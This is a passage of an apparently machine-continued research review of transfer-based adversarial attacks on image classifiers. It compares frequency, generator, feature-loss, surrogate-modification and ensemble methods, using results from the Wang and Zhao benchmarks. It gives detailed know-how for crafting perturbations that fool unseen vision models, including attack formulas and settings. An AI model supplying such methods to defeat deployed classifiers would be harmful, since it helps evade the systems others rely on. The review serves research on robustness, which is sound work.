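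For an ordinary gradient, these two calculations should give the same result. If A is the matrix that performs the DCT on a row of pixels and g is the gradient with respect to those pixels, the gradient with respect to the coefficients is Ag. Converting it back gives AᵀAg = g, because AᵀA is the identity matrix when the DCT preserves energy. Every sign then matches, so no pixels remain for the second update and FSA reduces to its base attack. The two results no longer match exactly if the software scales some coefficients differently.

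The results mostly fit this reasoning. Jin and colleagues tested FSA as a white-box attack on nine networks, with a budget of 1/255 and five steps. It raised I-FGSM's average success rate by only 0.21 points. I-FGSM was already close to 100% on most networks, which left little room for improvement. But even on Inception-v3, where I-FGSM started at 89.4%, FSA added only 1.4 points.

FSA helped TI much more, raising its success on ResNet-50 from 58.8% to 87.8%. TI blurs the gradient, so its pixel updates can differ from those of an unblurred frequency gradient. The frequency update may correct some of the harm that blurring does to a white-box attack with a very small budget. This would explain the gain even if the frequency domain adds no information. Jin and colleagues did not test transfer, so their results do not show whether combining the two gradients helps against unseen victims.

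### Generators that use frequencies

GE-AdvGAN, which trains its generator with the signs of gradients from frequency-changed images, averages 52.2% in the Wang benchmark. FAP averages 42.9%, the lowest of the seven generation-based attacks. LTP, which trains its generator to change the surrogate's features without using frequencies, averages 75.1%. But GE-AdvGAN beats LTP against DiffPure, by 45.3% to 26.0%. These attacks also differ in many other ways, so their scores don't isolate the effect of using frequency.

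Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) provide better evidence in *FACL-Attack* by adding frequency methods to an existing generator, BIA. They argue that middle frequencies carry information, such as shape, that stays useful across datasets, while low and high frequencies vary more between datasets. They number the frequencies in each direction from 0 to 223 and set the borders of the middle band at 7 and 112.

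Their attack uses these bands in two ways. During training, it adds noise to half of the images and randomly scales their low and high frequencies. It also splits each original image and its adversarial version into middle frequencies and the rest, then passes each part through the surrogate. The generator learns to minimise

sim(z_m, z′_m) − sim(z_lh, z′_lh)

in addition to BIA's own loss. Here z_m stands for the original image's middle-frequency features, z_lh for its low- and high-frequency features, and the primes mark the adversarial version. Sim is cosine similarity. This training pushes the middle-frequency features apart and keeps the others similar.

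Yang and colleagues trained the generator on ImageNet with a VGG-16 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10/255. The table lists the victims' accuracy (%) after each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The ImageNet column includes the surrogate, and the other column averages results on classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft.

| Training method | ImageNet | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
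| BIA, retrained | 24.2 | 49.7 |
| Random scaling of middle frequencies | 23.0 | 48.2 |
| Random scaling of high frequencies | 22.8 | 47.8 |
| Random scaling of low and high frequencies | 20.3 | 46.2 |
| Band-based feature loss only | 20.7 | 45.4 |
| Both parts of FACL-Attack | 19.7 | 44.1 |

Scaling the middle frequencies also helped slightly, although under the theory they should be left unchanged. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added noise may be responsible. Their settings support this, because the random factors change each coefficient by at most 1%, while the noise has a standard deviation of 8. For a typical photograph, the scaling changes pixels by less than one grey level on average, about a tenth as much as the noise.

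The feature loss provides stronger evidence that frequency bands can help. It lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on ImageNet and 4.4 on the other datasets, clearly more than the variation between training runs. But BIA has two optional modules that do not use frequency bands, and each performed at least as well as the complete FACL-Attack. Random normalisation, which imitates networks trained on other data, lowered accuracy to 17.9% on ImageNet and 43.2% on the other datasets. The second module, which directs the attack towards features that matter across datasets, lowered it to 19.6% and 40.7%. Adding FACL-Attack to this second module lowered accuracy further, to 16.9% and 38.5%, the best overall result.

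## Can a trained generator replace the search on each image?

BIA, the attack that FACL-Attack extends, is a generator, so the attacker computes all the gradients during training. At the usual budget of 16/255, the best generators fool ordinary CNNs almost every time. They do less well on transformers, and three of the four main generators do worse than DI, a simple per-image attack, when the budget is halved.

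### How the training works

The attacker starts with a generator G whose weights θ are random. Training repeats four operations:

1. G takes a training photograph x and outputs an altered version, with no limit on the changes.
2. The software clips this output so that no value differs from x by more than the training budget.
3. The surrogate, whose weights stay fixed, classifies the clipped image, and the software computes a loss.
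4. The software adjusts θ to make the attack stronger.

If the attacker wants to raise the loss L, the last operation is

θ ← θ + η · ∇_θ L(f(clip(G_θ(x), ε)), y)

where η is the size of the adjustment. The software computes the gradient backwards through the surrogate to the image, as in I-FGSM, and then on through the generator. I-FGSM would use it to change this one image. Here it changes the generator's weights, and with them the output for every later photograph.

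Zhao and colleagues describe the method as an adaptation of generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a second network train against each other. The attack trains only the generator, which learns to exploit weaknesses in one fixed surrogate. It can therefore overfit that surrogate, just as I-FGSM can.

A trained generator can attack a photograph in milliseconds, according to *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). In the Wang benchmark, MI-FGSM computes ten gradients per photograph, and targeted attacks take 300 steps.

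Leaving aside the generator's own computation, training it on 1.2 million photographs, using each one once, takes as many surrogate gradients as attacking 120,000 photographs with MI-FGSM, or about 4,600 with OPS at its default setting. Searching on each image therefore takes less computation overall for the 1,000 images in a benchmark. A generator is worth training when the attacker has a great many photographs or very little time for each.

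### From labels to features

The earliest of these generators, GAP, learns to raise the surrogate's cross-entropy loss. This loss gives a weak signal on photographs that the surrogate classifies confidently. Its gradient with respect to the true label's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is that label's probability. If the surrogate gives a photograph of a dog raw scores of 8 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat", then p is 0.997 and the gradient has size about 0.003.

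CDA, which appears as CDTP in the Wang benchmark, uses a relativistic cross-entropy loss instead:

L(f(x′) − f(x), y)

Here f gives the surrogate's raw scores, and the subtraction compares the scores after the attack with those before it. While the altered photograph still has the scores 8, 2 and 1, all three differences are zero. The loss is then calculated as if the three labels were equally likely, and the gradient is 0.67, about 200 times as large as it would be without the subtraction.

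*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), the paper that introduced CDA, reports better transfer with this loss than with plain cross-entropy. An attacker who trains CDA on paintings or cartoons, which may not belong to any ImageNet category, can use the surrogate's label for each unaltered picture as y.

LTP, which Zhao and colleagues call GAPF, needs no label. It trains the generator to maximise the distance between the features of the original and altered images at a middle layer of the surrogate. BIA also uses a feature distance, but first combines the layer's channels (its separate feature maps) into one.

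Zhao and colleagues suggest that BIA's pooling loses information, which would explain why GAPF transfers better. Suppose two channels have the values 5 and 1 at one position in the original image, and 1 and 5 at the same position in the altered image. The average is 3 in both, so a loss based on the average measures no difference, although the distance between the full features is 5.7.

DSVA takes its features from DINO and MAE, two vision transformers trained on unlabelled images. According to Wang and colleagues, DINO supplies features of the overall structure and MAE supplies features of local texture. The generator learns from the cosine similarity between the features of the original image and those of the altered image in both networks.

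### How well the generators transfer

The table compares three generators with three per-image attacks from earlier sections. All figures are success rates in per cent from the Wang benchmark, and the average covers all 13 columns.

| Attack | Method | Average | VGG-16 | ViT | PiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDTP (CDA) | Generator, relativistic loss | 69.6 | 99.2 | 38.3 | 44.6 | 68.7 |
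| LTP (GAPF) | Generator, feature distance | 75.1 | 99.8 | 53.5 | 69.7 | 94.1 |
| DSVA | Generator, self-supervised features | 58.5 | 90.3 | 56.3 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| BSR | Search on each image | 74.0 | 96.8 | 54.3 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| MEF | Search on each image | 77.5 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 80.8 | 88.3 |
| OPS | Search on each image | 91.2 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 96.3 |

LTP does about as well as BSR overall. It slightly beats OPS on VGG-16, Inception-v3 and the transformer Visformer, but its success rate drops to 53.5% on ViT, where OPS reaches 90.6%.

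DSVA beats the next-best generator on ViT by only 2.8 points, and it does much worse than LTP on PiT and Swin. Its transformer features may therefore help more against the original ViT design than against transformers in general.

Wang does not name a surrogate in the caption of the table for these attacks. The benchmark uses ResNet-50 unless stated otherwise, but DSVA fools ResNet-50 only 68.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% for VGG-16. An attack normally does best on its own surrogate, so some of the generators were probably trained against other networks. Earlier sections excluded the surrogate from the averages for gradient attacks, but that is not possible here because each generator's surrogate is uncertain.

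The Zhao evaluation has a similar problem. Its main results table is headed ResNet-50, but its list of settings gives ResNet-152 for GAP, CDA, GAPF and BIA. The next table shows those results as percentages, at the usual budget and at half of it.

| Attack | DenseNet-121, 16/255 | DenseNet-121, 8/255 | Inception-v3, 16/255 | Inception-v3, 8/255 | ViT, 16/255 | ViT, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
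| PGD baseline | 79.6 | 53.9 | 43.6 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| DI | 99.0 | 91.6 | 69.8 | 46.4 | 36.9 | 20.7 |
| GAP | 82.1 | 39.4 | 65.1 | 32.0 | 34.8 | 14.7 |
| CDA | 99.2 | 45.4 | 97.8 | 34.4 | 82.1 | 15.9 |
| GAPF | 99.6 | 93.5 | 99.2 | 49.2 | 72.5 | 22.9 |
| BIA | 97.1 | 72.3 | 88.2 | 41.6 | 50.3 | 18.7 |

CDA's success rate on ViT is 82.1% in the Zhao evaluation but 38.3% in the Wang benchmark, with the same budget. CDA also does better than GAPF on ViT in the first study and worse in the second. Different surrogates or training images could account for these discrepancies.

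Changing the surrogate can make a difference of this size. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, ran eight per-image attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and again with ResNet-152. All eight fooled ViT more often with ResNet-152, by 8 to 20 points. If Zhao and colleagues ran DI on ResNet-50 and the generators on ResNet-152, the difference in surrogate could explain BIA's 13-point lead over DI on ViT, but probably not CDA's 45-point lead.

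### Training at one budget and attacking at another

The attacker can train a generator at one budget and use it at another. Zhao and colleagues trained GAP at budgets from 4 to 32 and attacked at several budgets. The training budget shifted GAP's success by about 25 points, and training budgets between 8 and 16 gave the best results at every attack budget.

They found this surprising, since machine-learning models usually do best when the conditions of training and use match. The clipping may be part of the reason. With a training budget of 4, raising a pixel value by 5 or by 50 has the same effect, because both changes are clipped to 4. Training therefore doesn't control how far the generator exceeds the limit, which matters when the attacker raises the limit to 16.

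A training budget of 32 causes a different problem. If the generator raises two neighbouring values by 32 and 8, clipping at 16 leaves increases of 16 and 8, which changes the contrast between the values. Neither effect explains why a generator trained at 8 to 16 also works best at an attack budget of 4. A generator trained at 4 may fool the surrogate too rarely to learn much.

In the Zhao evaluation, at an attack budget of 8, CDA does worse than DI on all four undefended networks, and on DenseNet-121 it does worse even than the PGD baseline. At a budget of 16, CDA beats DI on all four.

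The smaller budget also changes how the losses compare. Zhao and colleagues conclude that generators trained on features outperform those trained on the surrogate's output. At 8/255, GAPF and BIA do beat GAP and CDA on every undefended network, but at 16/255, CDA beats BIA on all of them.

### One pattern for every photograph?

A universal perturbation is a single pattern U that fools a classifier when the attacker adds it to almost any photograph. GAP trains generators to make either universal or image-dependent perturbations. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) explains that, for universal ones, GAP feeds the generator a fixed random pattern instead of a photograph, so the output cannot depend on the photograph. The generators in the Zhao evaluation receive the photograph and could adapt to it, but several findings suggest that they adapt very little.

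Zhao and colleagues counted the wrong labels given to 5,000 altered images. Gradient attacks and input changes produced errors spread evenly over many labels, while the generators' errors fell mostly on a few. Almost all of the CDA images were labeled "harp". CDA's paper calls its perturbations "instance-agnostic", meaning they don't depend on the image.

A shared label does not prove a shared pattern, however. A targeted attack could turn every photograph into a "harp" by searching for a different perturbation each time. More direct evidence would come from splitting each perturbation into two parts:

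δ(x) = U + r(x)

U is the average perturbation over many photographs, and r(x) is what the generator adds to U for photograph x. The average energy of the perturbations equals the energy of U plus the average energy of r. If a pixel value changes by +16, +16, +12 and +16 in four photographs, its average change is 15, and U accounts for 225/228, or 99%, of the energy. If it changes by +16, −16, +12 and −8, the average is 1, and U accounts for less than 1%. An experimenter could also add the perturbation made for one photograph to another. If it works equally well there, tailoring it to the first photograph did not make it more effective.

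The results at the smaller budget fit the idea that CDA adds nearly the same pattern to every image. Zhao and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the features that Inception-v3 computes for a set of altered images with those for the originals. At 16/255 this distance was 1,099 for CDA and 66 for DI. At 8/255 CDA's distance fell to 76, and its success on Inception-v3 fell from 97.8% to 34.4%. A fixed pattern has to be strong enough to outweigh whatever the photograph shows, and at half strength it seems to fail on most photographs. A search on each image can adjust to the content, which may be why DI's success falls less. GAPF fits this explanation less well, because it still beats DI at the smaller budget.

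Zhao and colleagues leave open why generators behave this way. One possibility is that a constant pattern is easy for a network to learn, and that a pattern that already uses most of the budget leaves little room to adapt it to each image.

If a generator has in effect learned one pattern, the attacker no longer needs it and can save the pattern as an image file, then add it to each photograph with almost no computation. The attack is also easy for a defender to notice, because the classifier labels a stream of unrelated photographs "harp".

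OPS, a per-image attack, averages gradients over altered copies of one photograph, while a generator learns from many photographs. A pattern that works on all of them cannot depend on the details of any one, which may help it transfer to other networks. If so, the success would come from the number of photographs rather than from the generator.

An experimenter could test this by building a universal perturbation directly, summing gradient steps over the same training photographs with the same surrogate. If that perturbation transferred as well as CDA's, the trained network would add little except convenience. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* describes an early method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that similarly accumulated updates over the training images.

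The usual measure of uncertainty is also misleading for a universal pattern, because testing one pattern on 1,000 photographs shows how often it works but gives little information about the pattern another training run would produce. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images and report that 16 attacks, including the generators, gave identical numbers because they are deterministic. The numbers could only be identical if the generators were not retrained, so the repeats don't show how much success varies between training runs.

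### Searching with someone else's generator

Two newer attacks use a published image generator instead of training their own. They still search on each photograph, changing its latent, a compact set of numbers from which a decoder rebuilds the picture.

Chen (2024) introduced DiffAttack, which optimises the latent of a pretrained diffusion model to fool the surrogate. The optimisation also tries to keep the diffusion model's attention maps close to those of the original image, which helps preserve the picture. The attack is "unrestricted", meaning that its original design sets no fixed limit on pixel changes.

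DiffAttack averages 48.2% in the Wang benchmark, less than VMI-FGSM. It fools ResNet-50 92.3% of the time but does not exceed 51.3% on any other undefended network. Shaar and colleagues tested it with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and obtained rates within about two percentage points of Wang's on all eight undefended networks. ResNet-50 was therefore almost certainly its surrogate in the Wang benchmark too.

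DiffAttack's search took 68 seconds per image, compared with 0.53 seconds for GI-FGSM on the same graphics card. GI-FGSM is a momentum attack that averages 44.7% in the Wang benchmark. DiffAttack's main advantage is that people notice its changes less often.

Shaar and colleagues' own method, Latent Transfer Attack or LTA, uses the encoder and decoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The attacker encodes the photograph as a latent z and then minimises

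−(mean of L(f(t(Dec(z))), y) over random changes t) + λ · (mean excess over the budget)

Dec(z) is the decoded picture, and t resizes and crops it at random. The excess is how far a pixel change exceeds ε, or zero if it doesn't. For each image, LTA takes 150 steps with four random draws of t per step, which requires 600 surrogate gradients and takes 38 seconds. Every ten steps, it blurs the accumulated change to the latent, which removes small visible flaws.

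With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA fooled ViT in 71.3% of cases, compared with 49.5% for the best of the seven other attacks tested. Shaar and colleagues attribute the lead to the decoder, which turns small changes to the latent into smooth, low-frequency changes to the image. They confirmed on 100 images that LTA's perturbations have a larger share of low frequencies than those of the other attacks.

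A simpler explanation is that LTA changes the picture more, because it enforces the budget only through a weak penalty. With λ = 10, exceeding the budget by 16 grey levels at every pixel value adds a penalty of 0.63. Lowering the true label's probability from 10% to 1% improves the objective by 2.3, so the search can exceed the budget and still improve the objective overall.

LTA evidently exceeded the budget. Changing every value by exactly 16 gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.05, the lowest possible for any image within the budget. LTA's images averaged 22.26 with the ResNet-50 surrogate and 18.75 with VGG-16, which correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 20 and 29. Part of this change comes from the decoder, since encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack already changes it by about 13.

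Two other results also suggest that the limit was not effective. When Shaar and colleagues varied ε from 4 to 32, LTA's average success stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%, which would be very unlikely with an effective limit. When they removed parts of the method, the versions that made larger changes to the picture almost always transferred better, with success ranging from 81.9% for the smallest changes to about 98% for the largest. They attribute LTA's exceptionally high average success with VGG-16, 98.4%, to that network's generic features. But most of the other attacks did worse with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, and LTA's changes were by far the largest with VGG-16.

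Shaar and colleagues avoided strict clipping during the search because clipping the picture and encoding it again would disturb the latent. They could still have clipped the finished picture to 16/255 before testing it, so that the success rate could be compared with those of other attacks. They also left OPS out of their comparison, although it fools ViT in about 90% of cases with the same surrogate and a strict budget.

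## What is gained by changing the loss, the surrogate or the number of surrogates?

LTP trains a generator to change the surrogate's features, and an attacker who optimizes each image separately can use the same kind of loss. The attacker can also modify the surrogate or attack several surrogates at once. In the Wang benchmark, MI-FGSM averages 38.3%. The best attack that changes the loss averages 71.6%, the best that modifies the surrogate averages 86.4%, and the best that combines several models averages 74.1%.

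### Attacking the features that matter

According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks*, researchers had shown by 2018 that moving an image's intermediate features away from those of the original can improve transfer. The intermediate level attack (ILA) does this by taking a finished adversarial example and enlarging the change it causes in the features at one layer.

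A plain distance treats all features alike. Suppose a layer has two features with values 4 and 3. The first supports the true label with a weight of 0.5 and the second counts against it with a weight of −0.3, so the weighted sum is 1.1. Changing the features to 2 and 5 lowers the sum to −0.5, while changing them to 6 and 1 raises it to 2.7. Both changes move the features the same distance, but the second strengthens support for the true label.

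FIA, the feature importance-aware attack, uses such weights. The attacker first makes N copies of the original photograph, each with random pixels blanked out, and averages the gradients of the true label's raw score s_y with respect to the features at layer l:

w = (1/N) · Σ ∂s_y(x ⊙ Mₙ) / ∂f_l

Here Mₙ is a random mask. The attacker then looks for the image within the budget that minimises

Σ w ⊙ f_l(x′)

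where the sum runs over all features at the layer. Averaging over masked copies is meant to keep the weights of features that belong to the object and cancel those that depend on quirks of the surrogate. The attacker computes the weights only once. With the settings that Zhao and colleagues used, 30 copies and 50 steps, FIA takes about 80 gradients per image, while their input attacks take 250.

In the Zhao evaluation, FIA and NAA, which computes its weights from integrated gradients, did best among the five feature attacks. AA did worse than the PGD baseline on all three undefended CNNs, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its plain feature loss and lack of a cross-entropy term. The missing term can't be the whole reason, because FIA lacks one too, though FIA's weights carry information about the true label.

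BFA changes both parts of FIA. To suppress features that matter mainly to the surrogate, it computes the weights from the intermediate images of an iterative attack on the surrogate instead of from masked copies. It also treats features that support the true label separately from those that count against it, whereas FIA adds them together.

Wang and colleagues report average success rates of 38.6% for FIA and 71.6% for BFA. The 13 rates they print for each attack average 41.0% and 71.1%, so the table contains an error, but the discrepancy is small compared with BFA's lead.

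Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that existing feature attacks in effect perturb the features only once. P2FA instead perturbs the features several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for pixels that produce the perturbed features. It averages 69.3% in the Wang benchmark. It beats BFA on VGG-16 (97.9% against 94.1%) but does worse on ViT (43.7% against 52.7%).

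### Why do the benchmarks disagree about FIA?

FIA fools ViT 61.8% of the time in the Zhao evaluation but 12.6% in the Wang benchmark, although both use a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The table compares this gap with those of other attacks, using success rates (%) on ViT.

| Attack | What it changes | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Gradient | 31.4 | 14.5 |
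| DI | Input | 36.9 | 27.5 |
| SI | Input | 29.5 | 24.5 |
| ILA | Loss | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| NAA | Loss | 55.0 | 19.5 |
| FIA | Loss | 61.8 | 12.6 |

MI-FGSM is the best control because both studies ran it for ten steps. Its results differ between the studies by 17 points, about a third of the gap for FIA. Some of the disagreement is therefore unrelated to features and may come from different pretrained weights in the surrogate or the victim. The rest affects all three feature attacks, so a mistake in one implementation of FIA is unlikely to be the cause.

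The number of steps probably explains only part of the difference. The feature attacks ran for 50 steps in the Zhao evaluation and ten in the Wang benchmark, but so did DI and SI, and their success rates differ by only 9 and 5 points between the two. With momentum, FIA also needed only ten steps to fool the surrogate 98.0% of the time.

The choice of layer could matter much more. Zhao and colleagues got the best results from a middle layer of ResNet-50, conv3_x, and much worse results from the last layer. The code for *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which introduced FIA, also uses a middle layer, conv3_3 of VGG-16. Wang and colleagues give such settings only in their code. If they used a later layer, FIA would have been at a disadvantage. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, which introduced ILA, reports that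 an attacker can choose the layer without knowledge of the victim model.

The surrogate's weights are another plausible cause. Wang and colleagues recommend the updated ResNet weights in the torchvision library because stronger data augmentation during training made these networks more robust. If Zhao and colleagues used the older weights, the two studies attacked networks with the same architecture but different features. This would affect FIA more than DI, because FIA depends directly on the features one layer has learned.

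The choice of photographs is unlikely to explain the 49-point gap. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 validation images that all four of their CNNs classified correctly, and their ViT mislabelled only 5.3% of these before any attack.

An experimenter could separate these causes by running one implementation of FIA on both sets of ResNet-50 weights, at each layer, for 10 and 50 steps. Until someone does, BFA's lead of more than 30 points over FIA should not count as a measure of progress, because FIA may have been run with unsuitable settings. BFA's score still shows that a feature attack can transfer well on the Wang benchmark.

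### Changing the backward pass

Some attackers leave the surrogate's predictions alone and change only how the software computes the gradient. The skip gradient method, SGM, applies to networks such as ResNet, in which each block adds a correction to its input:

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + Fᵢ(zᵢ)

The first term is the skip connection, and Fᵢ is the residual function, made up of several layers. By the chain rule, the gradient at the block's input is the gradient at its output multiplied by 1 + ∂Fᵢ/∂zᵢ. SGM shrinks the second part:

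∂L/∂zᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ₊₁ · (1 + γ · ∂Fᵢ/∂zᵢ)

At each block, a path from the loss back to the image goes through either the skip connection or the residual function. Zhao and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which halves the gradient each time it goes through a residual function. A path through four residual functions is scaled by 0.5⁴, or 1/16, while a path that takes only skip connections keeps its full weight. This makes the gradient depend less on long chains of layers specific to the surrogate.

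Linear backpropagation (LinBP) changes how the gradient passes through ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero between layers. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. If an input is −0.1, the ordinary gradient through it is zero, even though raising the input by 0.2 would make the output positive. In the later part of the network, LinBP computes the gradient as if every ReLU had a slope of 1, so units with negative inputs also influence the perturbation. In residual blocks, it rescales the gradient to keep it from growing too large.

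Neither SGM nor LinBP requires additional gradients. In the Wang benchmark, SGM averages 46.5% and LinBP 46.6%, about 8 points above MI-FGSM. LinBP does better when the victim is VGG-16 (87.7% against 73.2%), while SGM does better when it is the transformer PiT (33.5% against 22.7%).

In the Zhao evaluation, LinBP fools DenseNet-121 98.1% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the PGD baseline. SGM's gain on this network is uncertain because its success rate is 90.3% in one table and 79.1% in another. The higher figure is more plausible, because at half the budget SGM succeeds 69.8% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the baseline.

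### A good surrogate can be a poor classifier

The intrinsic adversarial attack, IAA, changes the forward pass too. It replaces ReLU with a smooth curve, softplus:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β

A large β gives a curve close to ReLU, and lowering β rounds off the corner at zero. IAA also multiplies each residual function by a factor λ. The attacker chooses β and λ by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to decide which values to try next. The search favours values that align the attack with the gradient of the data distribution.

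Zhao and colleagues measured how such changes affect the surrogate itself. The table shows their results, in per cent, for ResNet-50 and five modified versions of it. RFA uses an adversarially trained network, and DSM uses one trained on another network's probabilities.

| Surrogate | Success on DenseNet-121 | Surrogate's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6 | 100.0 |
| SGM | 90.3 | 100.0 |
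| DSM | 95.7 | 97.6 |
| LinBP | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| RFA | 99.1 | 96.4 |
| IAA | 99.5 | 34.9 |

With IAA's changes, the surrogate misclassified about two thirds of the unaltered photographs, yet adversarial examples made on it transferred best. This is possible because the attacker supplies the true label, and the surrogate's gradient can be used to make that label less likely even when the surrogate predicts a different one.

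Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer is clearly negatively correlated with the surrogate's accuracy and with the other properties they measured, including how closely its output resembles the victim's. The evidence for a general rule is weak, because only IAA loses much accuracy, and it leads RFA by just 0.4 points on a victim that both fool almost every time. RFA does better on ViT, with 63.1% to IAA's 50.2%. The experiment does show that a surrogate doesn't need high accuracy for its attacks to transfer well, so an attacker shouldn't choose one by accuracy alone.

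IAA averages only 48.1% in the Wang benchmark, less than two points above SGM. Its success rate on ViT is 19.5% there, compared with 50.2% in the Zhao evaluation, and LinBP's is 18.9%, compared with 40.0%. Different network weights could also explain part of these gaps, since values of β and λ that suit one trained network may not suit another.

### Fine-tuning towards the data distribution

The distribution-relevant attack, DRA, has the highest average of all the surrogate modifications in the Wang benchmark. Before the attack, it fine-tunes the surrogate's weights θ to minimise

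L(f_θ(x), y) + λ · d(∇ₓ log p_θ(x | y), ∇ₓ log p(x | y))

Here p(x | y) is the distribution of real photographs in category y, p_θ(x | y) is the distribution implied by the surrogate, d is a distance measure, and λ weights the second term. The first term preserves the surrogate's ability to classify. The second makes the surrogate's gradients point towards images that are more typical of the category.

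For example, suppose a measurement of dog photographs follows a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. For a photograph that measures 6, the gradient of the log density is −(6 − 5)/2² = −0.25. The gradient is negative, so the attacker raises the measurement to make the photograph less typical of dogs. Other classifiers trained on similar photographs are likely to give the altered photograph a lower dog score too, whatever their architecture.

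DRA averages 86.4%, compared with 91.2% for OPS. On ViT, DRA reaches 75.3%, about five times MI-FGSM's 14.5%. It also beats OPS against the adversarially trained classifier (70.8% against 60.9%) and randomised smoothing (85.7% against 69.4%). Once the surrogate is fine-tuned, attacking it with MI-FGSM takes ten gradients per image, compared with 260 for OPS at its default setting. But the attacker needs training images and enough computing power to fine-tune an ImageNet network.

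These scores don't prove that DRA works because it matches the data distribution. Training a network to have particular gradients may also make its loss smoother, and Springer and colleagues obtained large gains with slightly robust surrogates without modelling the distribution. A fairer test would compare DRA with an adversarially trained surrogate of similar smoothness, using the same photographs and number of training steps.

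### Attacks designed for transformers

An attacker can also use a vision transformer (ViT) as the surrogate. A ViT represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every block, a small network called an MLP processes each token after the attention step.

Token gradient regularisation (TGR) scales down the gradient as it passes back through these parts and sets the most extreme token gradients to zero. If one component has gradients of 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 4.0 for four tokens, the fourth would dominate the update, although it may reflect a peculiarity of this ViT. TGR sets it to zero, so the other three tokens determine the direction of the update.

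With ViT as the surrogate, TGR averages 61.7% over all 13 columns and 58.6% when the ViT column is excluded. It reaches 75.1% on Swin, another transformer, and 80.3% on VGG-16. The benchmark has no result for plain MI-FGSM on a ViT surrogate, so we can't tell from it how much of these results is due to TGR and how much to using ViT as the surrogate.

LL2S, the strongest transformer attack in the benchmark, averages 75.6%. It exploits the redundancy of ViTs by varying which parts of the network contribute at each step, for example by randomly dropping attention connections and shuffling attention heads.

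An attacker doesn't need a transformer surrogate to fool transformers. With ResNet-50 as its surrogate, DRA beats TGR on PiT, Visformer and Swin. LL2S beats DRA on PiT (80.6% versus 77.7%) and Swin (92.7% versus 86.4%), but loses on Visformer (84.1% versus 88.7%).

### Combining several surrogates

The usual reasoning for ensemble attacks, as *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* puts it, is that an example which fools several models is more likely to fool another. An attacker can combine K surrogates in three ways. With weights wₖ that add up to 1, pₖ for the probability that surrogate k gives the true label, and zₖ for its raw scores, the losses are:

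- averaged probabilities: −ln(Σ wₖpₖ)
- averaged raw scores: the cross-entropy loss of Σ wₖzₖ
- averaged losses: −Σ wₖ ln pₖ

Whether an attack averages its surrogates' losses, probabilities or raw scores affects which surrogate it concentrates on. Suppose there are only two labels, and two equally weighted surrogates give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With averaged losses, the gradient with respect to each raw score has size wₖ(1 − pₖ), where wₖ is the surrogate's weight and pₖ is the probability it gives the true label. This is 0.05 for the first surrogate and 0.45 for the second, so the attack concentrates mostly on the network it has already fooled. Averaging probabilities or raw scores gives both networks equal weight in this example.

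SVRE, the variance-reduced method, addresses disagreement between the surrogates' gradients. It first computes the average gradient ḡ over all surrogates at the current image. Then it takes several trial steps, each using one randomly chosen surrogate k and a corrected gradient:

g = ∇Lₖ(x̃) − (∇Lₖ(x′ₜ) − ḡ)

Here x̃ is the trial image. Suppose a pixel's gradient at the current image is +0.6 on the chosen surrogate and +0.2 on average across the surrogates. The chosen surrogate deviates from the average by 0.4, and the correction subtracts this deviation from its gradient at the trial image. If that gradient is +0.5, the corrected gradient is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. SVRE accumulates the corrected gradients and uses them to update the current image.

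MBA, the "more Bayesian" attack, samples surrogates from a posterior, a distribution over network weights that gives higher probability to those that fit the training data well. The attacker estimates this distribution with a single fine-tuning run, which avoids training each surrogate separately, then draws several sets of weights from it and maximises the average loss of the resulting networks.

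Wang and colleagues' table gives little support for their conclusion that attacks which adapt the surrogates' weights or regularise their gradients outperform plain averaging. Nearly a third of each average in the table also comes from the four CNNs used as surrogates. The last column below averages only the four transformers and five defences. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | How it combines models | All 13 columns | Without the four CNNs |
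|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 alone | 38.3 | 27.7 |
| Plain averaging | Equal weights | 66.8 | 52.2 |
| AdaEA | Weights adapted to each surrogate's contribution | 67.1 | 52.6 |
| SVRE | Gradients corrected for disagreement | 66.2 | 51.4 |
| SMER | Weights chosen by reinforcement learning | 65.3 | 51.7 |
| CWA | Search for flat maxima shared by the surrogates | 59.7 | 43.2 |
| LGV | Versions collected while retraining one network | 58.8 | 44.4 |
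| MBA | Networks sampled from a posterior | 74.1 | 63.0 |

Going from one surrogate to four nearly doubles attack success on the nine remaining columns. More elaborate ways of combining the same four surrogates add almost nothing over plain averaging. AdaEA scores 0.4 points higher, which is too little to distinguish from chance, while SVRE and SMER score slightly lower and CWA scores 9 points lower.

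NRP may not be a fully independent test either. CWA does much worse than plain averaging on all four transformers but slightly better against NRP (96.0% versus 93.8%). This could be because the classifier behind the purifier is one of the surrogates. Leaving out NRP as well lowers plain averaging to 47.0% and MBA to 60.6%, so MBA's lead grows from 11 to 14 points.

### How many surrogates are enough?

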